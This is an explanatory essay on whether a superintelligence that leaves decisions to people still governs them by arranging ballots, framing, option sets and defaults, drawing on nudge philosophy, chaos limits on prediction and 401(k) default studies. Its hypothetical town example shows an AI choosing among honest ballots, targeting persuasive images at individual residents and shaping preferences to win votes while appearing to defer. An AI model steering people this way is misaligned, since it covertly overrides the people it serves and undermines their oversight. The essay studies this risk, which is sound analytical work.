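# Can a superintelligence leave people free if it must arrange their choices?

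## What it would mean for a superintelligence to leave people free

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task, including predicting what people will do. No such system exists. One hope is that a superintelligence would do the work and leave the decisions to people. Research on how the setting of a choice affects what people choose makes this hope harder to define. If every choice comes in some arrangement, and the arrangement affects what people choose, then a system that decides the arrangement may also be deciding the result.

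Suppose a town has an empty plot by the river. A superintelligence asks the residents what they want there, listens to their answers and draws up five plans: a swimming pool, a library, a covered market, a park and a block of flats for the elderly. The residents vote for the market, and a month later it is finished, exactly as drawn. Nobody has lied to the residents, threatened them or tampered with the ballots, and if they had chosen the pool, they would have got it.

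Suppose the superintelligence could have drawn up any of several thousand honest ballots, each with five decent plans, and knew which plan would win on each. The library would have won if an ice rink had replaced the park on the ballot. The flats would have won if they had been listed first, next to a photograph of a couple on the waiting list. The superintelligence knew all this and put out the ballot that led to a market. There is some truth in saying that the town decided and some in saying that the superintelligence did, since the building depended on the votes and the votes depended on the ballot.

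### The terms

The *choice environment* is everything about a situation that affects what people choose in it, whether or not anyone designed it. In the town it includes the ballot, and also the wet spring that makes a roof over the market stalls look like a good idea. *Choice architecture* is a choice environment that someone has arranged knowing how the arrangement will affect choices, and the *choice architect* is whoever arranges it. The rain isn't architecture, because nobody arranged it, but the date of the vote is if the superintelligence picks April because rain makes the market roof more appealing. The philosophers Ivanković and Moles (2025) draw roughly this distinction in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, and complain that earlier writers used such terms almost interchangeably.

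A *nudge* is a change in how options are arranged that predictably alters choices without removing any options or changing incentives much. Moving the park to the top of the ballot is a nudge. Leaving the library off the ballot isn't, because it removes an option, and a tax rebate for everyone who votes for the pool isn't, because it changes incentives. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges Do Not Undermine Human Agency*, counts reminders, warnings and GPS devices as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines.

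The *option set* is the list of alternatives that a person or group can actually choose among. The town's option set is five plans, although the superintelligence could have built thousands of others. A *default* is what happens to someone who makes no active choice. For instance, the superintelligence might count every unreturned ballot as a vote for the park. *Framing* is describing the same options in different ways. If two hundred pensioners are waiting for a flat and the block has room for sixty, the superintelligence can write on the ballot that the block would house sixty people or that it would leave a hundred and forty waiting. *Formal deference* means leaving the final decision, or a veto, to people and carrying out what they decide. The superintelligence in the town defers formally, and the word "formally" does not imply that the vote is a sham, since the superintelligence does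 build whichever plan wins.

Most of this vocabulary goes back to the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) described the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food influences what customers take. She has to put the food in some order, so they argued that it makes more sense to ask which influence to have than to object to influence as such. According to *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012), the phrase "choice architecture" came from a book Thaler and Sunstein published in 2008. Both works defended employers and governments who steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Thaler and Sunstein found it reassuring that some influence is unavoidable, but this is less comfortable when the architect is a superintelligence.

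### The argument

The uncomfortable version runs as follows.

1. Whenever a superintelligence puts a decision to people, it has to put it to them in some arrangement.
2. Different arrangements lead people to decide differently.
3. The superintelligence foresees what people would decide under each arrangement it could use.
4. Whoever foresees those differences, and settles which arrangement people get, governs the outcome.
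5. So a superintelligence that leaves the final decision to people, and faithfully carries it out, still governs the outcome.

How much control the second premise implies depends on how much the winning plan varies with the arrangement. By arranging alone, the superintelligence can bring about any plan that wins under at least one arrangement open to it, and no others. If the town wants a pool so badly that the pool wins under every arrangement, the superintelligence can't prevent it by arranging the choice, however well it foresees the vote. If every plan wins under some arrangement, the superintelligence can have whichever plan it prefers, and the vote only passes on that preference.

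Most decisions presumably lie somewhere in between. If a rearranged ballot moves two voters in a hundred from the leading plan to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by four points, which is enough to overturn a three-point lead but not a thirty-point one. So evidence that arrangements shift choices a little, on average, shows only that an architect can get what it wants when people are nearly evenly divided. That may happen fairly often if it arranges thousands of votes.

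For a vote, the foresight premise is less demanding than it may sound. Ivanković and Moles require only that an architect have a "fairly good idea" of how each arrangement will influence a group. Their cafeteria manager cannot tell what any particular customer will eat, and the superintelligence likewise does not need to know how any one resident will vote. A competent human pollster already has some foresight of this kind about some ballots. A superintelligence would have it about nearly all ballots, including ones that nobody has tried.

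Arranging people's choices does not seem to be enough to take their decisions away. Sunstein points out that people always act within some choice architecture: shops have layouts, menus have an order, and much of contract law consists of rules that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. If arrangement were enough, nobody would ever have made a decision. This rules out any version of the argument that rests on the first two premises alone, but it is a weaker objection to the full version. The arrangements Sunstein lists come from many people, and he allows that some are customs that no single person designed. Shopkeepers and legislators also know only roughly what their arrangements do. In the town, one architect settles the whole ballot and knows what each version would produce. Sunstein himself finds nudges unacceptable when they amount to an elite imposing its preferences, so he too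 thinks it matters who does the arranging and to what end.

### Four things an architect may settle

So far "arrangement" has covered several things that differ a good deal in strength. In the town there are at least four.

The mildest way to arrange people's choices is through presentation, which covers the wording, the pictures, each plan's position on the page, and the treatment of unreturned ballots. All five plans remain available to anyone who wants them, but presentation can still affect which one people prefer. The philosopher Grill (2014) writes in *Expanding the Nudge* that one of the best-known results in psychology is that people's preferences vary with how the alternatives are described, even when the descriptions are short, clear and logically equivalent.

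The superintelligence also chooses which plans the residents see. Showing five is sensible by human standards. Johnson and colleagues weigh the chance that a longer list includes something a person really likes against the effort of reading it, and suggest starting with four or five options, none plainly worse than another. But limiting the number of plans doesn't determine which ones are shown, and a superintelligence could choose its five from an enormous number of possible buildings. Johnson and colleagues add that a choice architect can offer more options to people who ask. That would help the town somewhat, but residents would have to know that something was missing, and the same superintelligence would choose the extra plans.

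The order of decisions can also affect the outcome. Suppose the town votes first on whether the new building should earn money, and only afterwards on which building to have. A majority for "yes" rules out the library and the park before anyone has compared either with the market. Order also has subtler effects. Johnson and colleagues report an experiment in which people configured a product feature by feature and accepted the preset level more often when they began with the features that offered the most alternatives.

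Finally, a superintelligence can shape the preferences people bring to a choice. Suppose it runs a temporary market in the main square for a year before the vote, until half the town cannot imagine a Saturday without it. Even if the ballot is fair and the result perfectly matches what people want, the superintelligence will have had a large part in making them want it. *Intent aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, contends that AI safety research has concentrated on representing human values accurately and has neglected how those values change.

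By definition, a nudge changes only how options are presented and leaves the options and incentives more or less as they were. The line between presentation and preferences is not sharp, and Thaler and Sunstein themselves write that starting points shape preferences without most observers noticing. But influencing which dish someone picks today is very different from lastingly changing their taste. An argument about nudges would therefore have to be extended to cover an architect who removes an option, for example by dropping the library from the ballot.

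Part of the extension comes from Grill, who calls the design of the options themselves *jolting*. He argues that the psychology behind nudging supports jolting too, because adding or removing an option also affects which preferences people form. As a graduate student in Stockholm, he kept buying sweets from vending machines in an underground station, and regretted these purchases more than those from a staffed kiosk. A nudger would put the less unhealthy products at eye level, while a jolter might remove the machines or never install them. Grill observes that never installing them need not frustrate anyone, since people start wanting sweets on that platform only once the machines are there. He is defending jolting as a tool for legitimate aims, but the same effect is less welcome in the town, where residents who never see a plan for a botanical garden will not miss one, and so will not complain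 that the superintelligence left it out.

The premise that some arrangement is unavoidable arguably gets stronger when it is extended to the option set, because no resident could read through everything a superintelligence might build, and something has to shorten the list. The residents could draw up their own plans, but they would probably still ask the superintelligence what each would cost and whether it would stand up. If there are several decisions, they have to come in some order. The premise is doubtful for preferences. Living with a superintelligence will change a town, but it seems the superintelligence could choose not to run a market for a year in order to win a vote.

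### What "governs" can mean

The fourth premise is that the architect *governs* the outcome, which could mean that it has influence, control or domination. Anything that makes a difference to a choice has *influence* over it, as the wet spring does. An agent has *control* if it foresees that difference and settles it, as the superintelligence does when it picks the ballot. An agent has *domination* if it can impose its will unchecked, whether or not it ever does.

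The middle notion is close to one used by Ivanković and Moles, who distinguish control over an environment, which anyone in charge of a cafeteria has, from control over its effects on behaviour, which only someone who can predict those effects has. Control and domination can also exist without each other. A town clerk who writes the ballots and knows his neighbours well may control many votes, but he dominates nobody because the council can dismiss him. A superintelligence that picked its five plans at random, without working out how the town would vote on them, would have given up control of the result. It would still dominate the town if it could ignore the vote whenever it liked and nobody could stop it.

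If "governs" means "influences", the fourth premise is true and the conclusion is harmless, since the weather governs the town in the same sense. If it means "controls", the premise is true more or less by definition, and the argument depends on whether arrangements change decisions and whether the superintelligence foresees the changes. If it means "dominates", the premise is false as it stands. Someone would also have to show that the residents have no way to check or replace their architect.

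People might keep some agency even under a superintelligence's complete control. In an online discussion titled *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one participant imagines a system that arranges the inputs to a person's decision so that he sips his water at one moment rather than three seconds later, because the earlier sip is better by a minute fraction of a percent. If the system arranged everything else in the world this way, the participant would call it a total loss of human control, but not necessarily of human agency. The essay *The Solved World* takes a harder line. It argues that any area of life a superintelligence sets aside for people to run themselves is an enclosure, however large and comfortable, because the superintelligence has already determined the conditions under which they act.

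### Where each premise can fail

The school cafeteria tests the premise that some arrangement is unavoidable, because it is doubtful whether an arrangement can be neutral once someone knows its effects. How far arrangements change decisions is an empirical question. Pension plans and search engines with preset options provide evidence about presentation, and a flying club's vote provides evidence about the option set and the order of decisions. AI advisers bear on both the premise that arrangements change decisions and the premise about foresight, because an adviser that reliably steers people must in some way be predicting them. Bob, whose assistant changes the preferences it serves, is the extreme case of an arrangement changing decisions. The old example of a slave with a kind master concerns the fourth premise, and whether power that nobody uses is still a way of governing.

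The forum post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* proposes consulting people in simulated histories, some of which contain no superintelligence. This challenges the conclusion directly, because people there might be able to decide beyond the architect's reach. The post also denies that people lose their agency merely because something else foresees their decisions or carries them out.

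## The school cafeteria: whether an arrangement can be neutral once its effects are known

If the superintelligence wanted to leave the town's decision alone, it would look for a ballot that favours none of the five plans. Writers on nudging have argued for about two decades over whether a neutral arrangement exists, often using school lunches as their example. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* opens with Carolyn, who directs food services for a large city's schools and discovers that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as a quarter by rearranging them. Carolyn is fictional, and Kelly notes in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that Thaler and Sunstein assert this effect without proving it. But the argument requires only that the order of the food affect what some students choose.

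Carolyn's friends suggest that she arrange the food to make the students best off, at random, or so that they pick what they would choose on their own. They also suggest favouring the suppliers who offer the largest bribes, or maximising profits. Thaler and Sunstein object that the third option, which sounds neutral, is unclear because every cafeteria puts its food in some order. They are right about students whose lunch depends on what they see first. But Kelly mentions students with a settled preference for a cheeseburger and fries, who will presumably eat that wherever it is placed, so it is clear what they would choose on their own. It is unclear only for students without settled preferences, and those are the students Carolyn can influence by arranging the food.

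In *The Cafeteria*, an extract from their book, Thaler and Sunstein compare a choice architect to an architect of buildings, who must eventually build some particular building. Thaler (2008) said more bluntly in a talk, *Master Class 2008*, that it is impossible not to meddle, so we had better meddle in a good way. This is the *inevitability argument*, that arranging choices deliberately is not wrong in itself because some arrangement must influence choosers. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that objecting to choice architecture as such is pointless. If they are right, a superintelligence can answer complaints about its ballot by saying that it had to print some ballot.

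### What cannot be avoided

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wrote that a form of paternalism cannot be avoided. Kelly replies that, by their own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if it tries to make the choosers better off, so a cafeteria director who arranges the food to maximise her bribes is not being paternalistic. Thaler and Sunstein may have meant that a decent director, who has ruled out bribery and similar motives, has to be paternalistic. Kelly offers a counterexample to this too, in which a cafeteria in Ohio can put one of two dishes at the front of the line. Greens with Chilean sea bass would be better for the customers' health, but an egg salad sandwich would not require shipping fish from Chile. A director who puts the egg salad first for the good of people in general, rather than of her customers, means well but is not being paternalistic.

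Whether nudging is avoidable depends on how it is defined. Kelly uses the broad definition in *Nudge* and accepts that nudges are inevitable. Ivanković and Moles disagree because Carolyn could put the desserts so far away that fetching one is a real nuisance. That would not be a nudge, since a nudge must be easy to resist. An architect can therefore avoid nudging by steering people more forcefully, but that doesn't help anyone who wants less steering.

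Nobody can avoid being influenced by their surroundings, a claim Ivanković and Moles call true but trivial. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) insists that choice architecture "cannot be wished away", and observes that television viewers prefer channels with low numbers even when switching takes almost no effort. He adds that rules that grew out of custom also nudge people. In the terms used here, these are points about choice environments, designed or not, and an opponent of nudging can accept them all.

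Sunstein allows that architects can aim for some kinds of neutrality, such as between religions, between men and women, and across political views. These are worth having, but the superintelligence's ballot could be neutral in all these ways and still be the one on which the market wins, because treating groups of residents fairly doesn't make a ballot neutral between plans.

### Influence with somebody behind it

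Critics of nudging object specifically to deliberate influence. *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, argues that calculated shaping of a choice "imposes the will of one agent on another", even when an undesigned setting would have influenced the choice just as strongly (quoted at length in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, 2018). Hausman and Welch want to protect autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a voluntary pension plan gives her staff another option. But if she designs the plan around what she knows of their inertia, their saving reflects her tactics as well as their own weighing of the alternatives.

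By this standard, a nudge can intrude more than a law does. Hausman and Welch imagine that subliminal messages work and that the government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during evening television. They compare a viewer who then brushes his teeth with a driver who resents wearing a seat belt but does so to avoid a fine. The driver has at least made her own decision, though the fine has worsened her options.

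The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff concluded in 2012 that a government cannot stop influencing people but can decline to nudge them. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson makes the narrower point that manipulation requires someone who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way. In his view, officials who enrol workers in a pension automatically are not manipulating anyone if they actually want workers with good reasons to leave to do so. The same default might be manipulative if the officials were determined to keep everybody in.

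Gingerich (2015) separates two worries about nudges, one about their effect on people's capacity to deliberate and the other about the relationship they create between a government and its citizens. If an accidental cafeteria layout would have had the same effect on a student's thinking, Carolyn's deliberate layout does no extra damage to his deliberation. Any remaining complaint must be about the relationship, in which his lunch now depends on what she wants. Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* discusses a version of this complaint, that such power is objectionable when nobody can check it.

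The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers a counterexample to the inevitability argument. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that hardly excuses Jones for bumping his rival off the train.

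The example refutes the simple argument that whatever happens anyway by accident is fine to do on purpose, but it less clearly describes Carolyn's situation. Jones could have stood still without knowing whom the bumps would hit. Suppose instead that the car is so full that someone will fall out at the next stop, and Jones knows who it will be for each way he might stand, including the way he is standing now. He then has to choose who falls, so we can blame him for choosing his rival but not for making a choice.

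Hausman and Welch accept that shaping choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable, and they note that the location of the dishes would have affected the students' choices however Carolyn displayed them. So the two sides are closer than they seem. They disagree about whether deliberate shaping, as opposed to the kind of influence that weather and furniture have, can ever be unavoidable.

### Carolyn, Bill and James

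Ivanković and Moles argue that an arrangement can be neutral, and that it becomes neutral once the architect knows enough about its effects. In their version of the example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria, where a customer recognises her layout from a magazine article on healthy eating and complains that she is manipulating him. She answers that she has a fairly good idea how her customers will respond to any layout she could use, including the current one. Whatever she does, she will be choosing a layout knowing what it promotes.

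Naïve Bill, by contrast, has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effects of exactly one layout. If he gets a cafeteria and uses that layout, the customer has a better complaint. Bill could have used any other layout without knowing its effects, so he chose to steer people when he didn't have to.

Suppose the customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. A skeleton staff runs the cafeteria for a while without knowing how the layout affects people's choices, and by accident puts the food back almost exactly as she had it. Then the cafeteria hires James, who knows as much as Carolyn did. He sees what the layout does and is happy to leave it alone. The customer is eating the same lunches for the same reasons, and the person in charge again knows why and could change it. If the customer has no grievance against James, it is hard to see what grievance he had against Carolyn,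 who differs only in having moved the trays.

All three managers control the cafeteria, but only Carolyn and James control its effects whatever they do. Bill controls them only when he uses the one layout he understands.

1. Carolyn has to leave some layout in place, and the existing layout is one of the candidates.
2. She can reliably predict what each candidate will lead customers to choose.
3. So whichever layout she leaves in place, she knowingly settles what it promotes.
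4. So it does not count in favour of a layout that nobody designed it.

The last step depends on two moral claims. One is that the difference between acting and omitting to act becomes too small to matter when the same person can foresee the effects of both and bring about either. Ivanković and Moles make this claim only for such cases and do not say that acting and omitting are always equivalent. They think the case is even stronger when there is no existing arrangement to leave alone, as when a new building goes up or a new regulation needs a default. The town's ballot is an example, because it does not exist until the superintelligence writes it.

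The other claim is that intending an effect is also morally close to merely foreseeing it. Suppose a manager prominently displays food with added iron, which benefits most customers but could seriously harm the few with hemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. She doesn't intend the harm, but she has to answer for it if she can predict it. Ivanković and Moles reason that she must then also answer for predictable harm from a layout she inherited and kept.

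Ivanković and Moles cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003), in which people often judged a merely foreseen harm as though the agent had intended it. This support is modest because, as they acknowledge, people usually don't treat foreseen benefits the same way, and most nudges are supposed to be beneficial. People's judgments about intention also don't settle whether intention matters morally. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby gives a better reason, writing that insight into how a setting affects choice means "intentionality is forced, in a sense". Someone who must choose an arrangement, and knows what each one does, can hardly claim that the result just happened.

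Wilkinson's emphasis on intention still matters, though. One manager may want her customers to eat salad, while another knows that her layout sells salad but wouldn't mind if it didn't. Their customers may eat the same lunches today. But if the customers get used to the layout and drift back to chips, the first manager will try something else and the second won't. Over a year, an architect with a goal can have much more control than one who merely foresees the effects.

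### What the argument leaves open

Ivanković and Moles discuss what an architect may do and explicitly leave open the direction in which she should steer. Suppose a knowledgeable architect must choose between an unmodified cafeteria and one rearranged so that customers notice healthy food they would otherwise overlook. They hold that being unmodified is no reason to prefer the first cafeteria, but she still needs reasons to prefer the rearranged one. If Carolyn takes bribes, their argument doesn't defend her, because the complaint against her is about the bribes.

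Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, reaches a similar position by considering the architect's rights. Since architects unavoidably contribute to people's choices, they may consider what they are contributing to, and Pedersen thinks this is often within their legitimate sphere of control. But that doesn't settle which choices they should favour. Kelly points out that experiments on framing don't settle it either, because they show how much each presentation influences people, and an architect who wants to rank the presentations needs a separate moral standard.

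For a town with a superintelligent architect, the conclusion that arranging choices is permissible matters less than the reason for it. Carolyn is blameless for arranging because she cannot avoid making her customers' choices depend on her will. Hausman and Welch found that dependence troubling, and if Ivanković and Moles are right, a sufficiently knowledgeable architect cannot remove it by standing back. The inevitability argument is therefore a defense against the charge that the superintelligence has done something wrong, but it also supports the worry that the superintelligence governs the vote.

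### Four ways out

One proposed solution is to choose the layout at random, so that no person is "under anyone else's control", a phrase Ivanković and Moles take from a 2013 paper by Wilkinson. They reply that it is often unclear what randomising would involve. A landscape architect cannot easily randomise a park, nor can a doctor easily randomise how she frames a diagnosis.

Even where randomising is possible, they object that it might produce a layout that predictably harms people, such as one that puts iron-rich food in front of customers with hemochromatosis. Most people would want Carolyn to remove such layouts before the draw, but she would then be using her knowledge of the effects to decide which layouts customers may face. If she may remove the harmful ones, it is unclear why she should keep the ones that do nobody any good. Each time she removes a layout because of its effects,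 she reintroduces some of the design that the draw was meant to remove.

Five plans can appear on a ballot in 120 different orders. Suppose that the market would win under 60 of them, the flats under 40 and the pool under 20. A draw among all 120 gives the market an even chance. If the superintelligence first strikes out the 20 that lead to the pool, on the ground that children may drown, the market's chance rises to 60 in 100. If it also finds a reason to strike out the 40 that lead to the flats, the draw is still random, but the market is certain to win. Randomising reduces the architect's control only to the extent that the layouts left in the draw lead to different results.

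Randomising works better when the parts of an arrangement are interchangeable. The superintelligence could print the five plans in a different order for different residents, so that each came first on a fifth of the ballots and none gained more than the others from its place on the page. It could not rotate the wording in the same way, because a sentence praising a library does not fit a swimming pool. The superintelligence could also foresee which plan would win if the order were randomised, and might choose to randomise for that reason. It would be safer for the town to set the rule itself, before anyone knew what the plans were.

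A second way to avoid the problem is to keep experts out of jobs in which they arrange choices. On this view the cafeteria was right to sack Carolyn and wrong to hire James. Ivanković and Moles concede that choice architecture would not be inevitable where this is feasible, but they doubt that it often is. They quote Grill's observation that choice architecture gets harder to avoid as behavioural findings spread, and even a layperson who runs a cafeteria for long enough will notice what sells. If someone with expertise will end up arranging the choices anyway, they would rather it were Carolyn than Bill. They also think that keeping experts out may leave people to their own weaknesses, or to sellers who exploit those weaknesses for profit. A town could forbid a superintelligence to write ballots, but it would then rely on human drafters, who would have less control over the result and would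 probably write worse ballots.

A third possibility is that the architect ignores what it knows. This is hard for a person to do and harder to prove. Grill notes that policy-makers could ban designers from considering behavioural effects, but would struggle to monitor the ban. James's case also shows why ignoring the effects may not be enough. If he knows what the layout does and resolves not to think about it, he can still change it, and the layout he leaves in place still affects what customers eat.

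It would be better if the architect never worked out the effects. Perhaps someone could build a superintelligence that drafts ballots without forecasting votes, though no one could ask the same of Carolyn. But an adviser that could have learned that a ballot would mislead the elderly residents, and chose not to look, seems negligent rather than neutral. The threshold for reliable prediction is also low. Carolyn meets it because she is usually right, despite occasional mistakes, and a system that understands people well enough to explain five building plans to them would presumably meet it without running any forecast.

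The remaining way to avoid influencing people's choices is to make them less susceptible to the arrangement. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argued in 2005 that surroundings influence people only as long as they remain subject to irrational influences, and pointed to evidence that asking people to give reasons for their choices reduces framing effects. Ivanković and Moles imagine Carolyn putting up posters about how layouts work and telling her staff to ask students why they are choosing a particular food. Jeff, a high school senior, reads the posters for several days and follows the advice for a while. Then he gets busy with exams and his social life, and the layout affects what he picks for lunch again.

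Jeff's attention is limited, and if every shop and website prompted him to reflect, he would have to ignore most of the prompts. So reflection protects people in the few decisions they choose to reflect on. The riverside plot might well be one of these, since a town rarely decides what to build there. If a superintelligence asked for a hundred decisions a week, most residents would soon give each one as little thought as Jeff gives lunch. And however carefully residents reflect, they can only consider the plans they have in front of them.

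### A Carolyn who can predict each customer

Ivanković and Moles do not extend their argument to superintelligence. They mention AI once, in a footnote, as something that might one day eliminate the role of choice architect. Their argument applies to a limited range of cases, because human architects rarely know enough. Carolyn can predict only how groups will choose, much as a casino's designers can arrange for most gamblers to lose over a series of plays without knowing whether a particular gambler will pull the lever. She also has only a few layouts to compare. The following discussion of what happens to the argument without these two limits goes beyond anything they claim.

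Having more layouts to choose from makes deliberate steering easier for a human architect to avoid. One of Ivanković and Moles's examples is a prison warden who has only green and red paint, and good evidence that green calms inmates while red makes them aggressive. Though no expert, the warden cannot paint the walls without knowingly affecting the inmates. With two hundred colours in the storeroom, the warden could pick an untested one and, like Bill before he tries out his trick, not know its effect. A superintelligence that could predict the effects of all two hundred colours would not have this option.

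Adding possible ballots may also widen the range of results, because every plan that could win under a ballot on the shorter list still can, and other plans may become able to win. The warden can say that the only options were green and red. A superintelligence with thousands of honest ballots has a weaker excuse, since it had to print one of them but did not have to print the one it chose. Nearly everything that residents care about depends on why it chose that ballot, so the direction of steering, which Ivanković and Moles reasonably set aside as a separate question, becomes the main question.

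Predicting how individuals will respond makes an architect stronger in a different way. Suppose a photograph of a couple on the housing list would win sixty residents over to the flats and put off forty, who would feel emotionally manipulated. An architect who knows only the totals can print the photograph on every ballot and gain a net twenty votes. If it knew how each resident would respond, it could send the photograph only to the sixty and gain all sixty votes. Its gain would triple because it would no longer lose the forty, even though the residents would be no more suggestible than before. A rule that every resident must get the same ballot would bring the gain back down to twenty.

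Individual prediction also changes what the architect can honestly tell a person who complains. Carolyn could tell the disgruntled customer that she had no idea what he in particular would have for lunch, but a superintelligence that had predicted his choice could not say the same. Hausman and Welch's phrase about one agent imposing its will on another seems a little strong for a cafeteria manager who shifts average demand for salad. It fits better when the architect knew that this resident would vote for the flats if he saw the photograph and for the library if he didn't.

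But predicting what someone will do does not by itself give control over him. The student who wants a cheeseburger wherever it is placed may be the easiest to predict, yet Carolyn cannot change his choice by rearranging the food. Better prediction increases an architect's control only over people who would choose differently under the different arrangements it could use. A superintelligence may find many more arrangements that change people's choices than Carolyn would, since it could search combinations of wording, timing and pictures that no human has tried. The cafeteria argument cannot establish how many such arrangements exist.

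This argument may also prove too much. If James controls the effects of a layout he leaves alone, a superintelligence may control the effects of everything it could rearrange but doesn't, including every shop window and dinner table in the town. Ivanković and Moles avoid this result for human architects by speaking of a *designated* environment. Carolyn answers for her own cafeteria and not for the one across the road, even if she knows the effects of its layout.

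Unlike someone who runs a school cafeteria, a superintelligence has no naturally limited area to arrange. If it may alter anything, leaving family dinners alone is also a decision about them. If people limit what it may alter, it can foresee effects outside those limits without controlling them, because control requires the ability to change the environment as well as knowledge. This suggests that people worried about a superintelligence arranging their choices should pay at least as much attention to what it can change as to what it can predict. It is harder to say whether "doing nothing" can then serve as a baseline for measuring an AI's influence, a question that the case of Bob's assistant tests.

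### Whether chaos brings the limits back

So far we have assumed that the superintelligence can predict whatever it likes, but there may be limits on prediction that no amount of intelligence can remove. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that such limits follow from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for a few days, and after about ten they do worse than a guess from historical climate data. Some uncertainty at the atomic scale can't be removed, so even a superintelligence can predict a chaotic system only so far ahead.

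Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, and that this might make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over someone. They report that individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always. They say it is still at least partly unsolved whether chaos in a whole brain carries uncertainty from the atomic scale up to behaviour.

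If they are right, the superintelligence could not predict what a particular resident will do next spring. But Carolyn predicted only groups, and she still couldn't avoid steering. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not, and an architect needs only the statistics to arrange a vote. They also describe exceptions in which the statistics drift unpredictably. If a town's tastes behave like that over several years, a superintelligence could not reliably arrange today for a market to win in five years.

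It might still do so for a vote next week. A cafeteria layout affects a customer in the minute between picking up a tray and paying, and a ballot affects a voter in about the time it takes to read. Chaos limits forecasts over long periods, so it protects people more from slow campaigns to change them than from the arrangement of a single choice. Chaos doesn't reduce the number of ballots a superintelligence could write, although it might make the results of some impossible to foresee.

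Replies to Heninger and Johnson's post raise another problem: an architect need not predict far ahead if it can keep making corrections. One commenter returns to their example of pinball, in which a good player keeps the ball where he can still act on it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. This is an argument rather than evidence about people, but it fits the manager who changes the layout whenever her customers drift back to chips, since she doesn't need to predict months ahead what they will eat.

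Another commenter finds the same point mildly reassuring, though only for systems that are weakly superintelligent. The commenter reasons that if an AI has to keep intervening because a person's mind is chaotic, a nature retreat would be enough to clear its influence. For the town, the equivalent would be a few weeks before the vote when the superintelligence could neither observe the residents nor send them anything. The residents would return with clearer heads, but they would still be voting on a ballot that the superintelligence had written before they left.

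## Pension and search-engine defaults: how far people follow what is preset

If the superintelligence counts every unreturned ballot as a vote for the park, the number of votes this adds depends on how many residents don't return their ballots, which we can't work out from arguments about cafeterias. Economists have measured similar numbers, mostly by studying what employees do about their pensions. Defaults show the effect of presentation alone, because a default removes no options and people can usually reject it in a few minutes.

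### A company that changed its default

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health-care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a retirement account funded from employees' wages. Under the old rules, employees saved nothing by default. To join, they had to fill in a form or make a phone call, choose how much of their pay to contribute, up to 15%, and divide the money among nine funds. In April 1998 the company started enrolling new staff automatically. Unless they opted out, it put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk fund similar to a savings account. They could change the rate or the fund at any time.

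In June 1999, 86% of employees hired under the new rules were in the plan, against 49% of those hired in the year before the rules changed. These commonly quoted figures understate the effect, because the earlier employees had had about a year longer to sign up. When the earlier group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, as the newer group had in June 1999, only 37% had joined. The company had also stopped making new staff wait a year before joining, which could have explained part of the rise. But among employees who were never automatically enrolled, those who could join early and those who had to wait were about equally likely to be in the plan after 15 to 27 months (49.4% and 48.7%). So the default seems to account for nearly all of the difference. If Ivanković and Moles are right about known effects, a company that has read these results controls the effect of whichever default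 it keeps.

The default raised saving much less than it raised participation. About 11% of the earlier participants had chosen to contribute 3%, but 76% of the new ones were contributing at that rate. This was partly because the default brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing. Madrian and Shea calculated that if that were its only effect, about 53% of new employees would have been contributing 3%, but 65% were. So roughly one new employee in eight would have joined anyway at a different rate, presumably higher in most cases, but ended up at 3% because the company had preset it. Average contributions among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Participation more than doubled, but average saving across all employees, including those who saved nothing, rose by only about two-fifths, from about 2.7% of pay to about 3.8%.

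Lower-paid employees were much more likely to keep the default. Of those earning under $20,000 a year, 74% kept both the preset rate and the preset fund, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. If the same held in the town, counting unreturned ballots as votes for the park would mostly add votes from poorer residents.

### Why people leave a default alone

Madrian and Shea gave most weight to the effort of choosing and the procrastination it causes. Under the old rules, employees faced a huge number of combinations of rates and funds, and people tend to put off a decision as it gets more complicated. Under the new rules, they first had to decide only whether to accept 3% or save nothing. Participation under the old rules rose with time at the company, as it would if employees had meant to join but put it off.

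The new employees who opted out of the plan did so in their first month, and participation then stayed at around 85%. This suggests that the rest weren't staying only because they were procrastinating too, and Madrian and Shea infer that most employees did want to save. If so, the default partly helped them do something they already wanted to do. However, participants gradually moved away from the preset rate and fund, and the share who kept both fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months.

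A default can also look like advice. Some employees were hired before the change but joined the plan only after it. The company never enrolled them automatically, so they had to pick a fund themselves, yet they were much more likely than colleagues who had joined earlier to choose the money market fund, the default for new staff. Saving effort can't explain this, because they had to choose a fund anyway. Madrian and Shea think at least some of them took the default as the company's recommendation.

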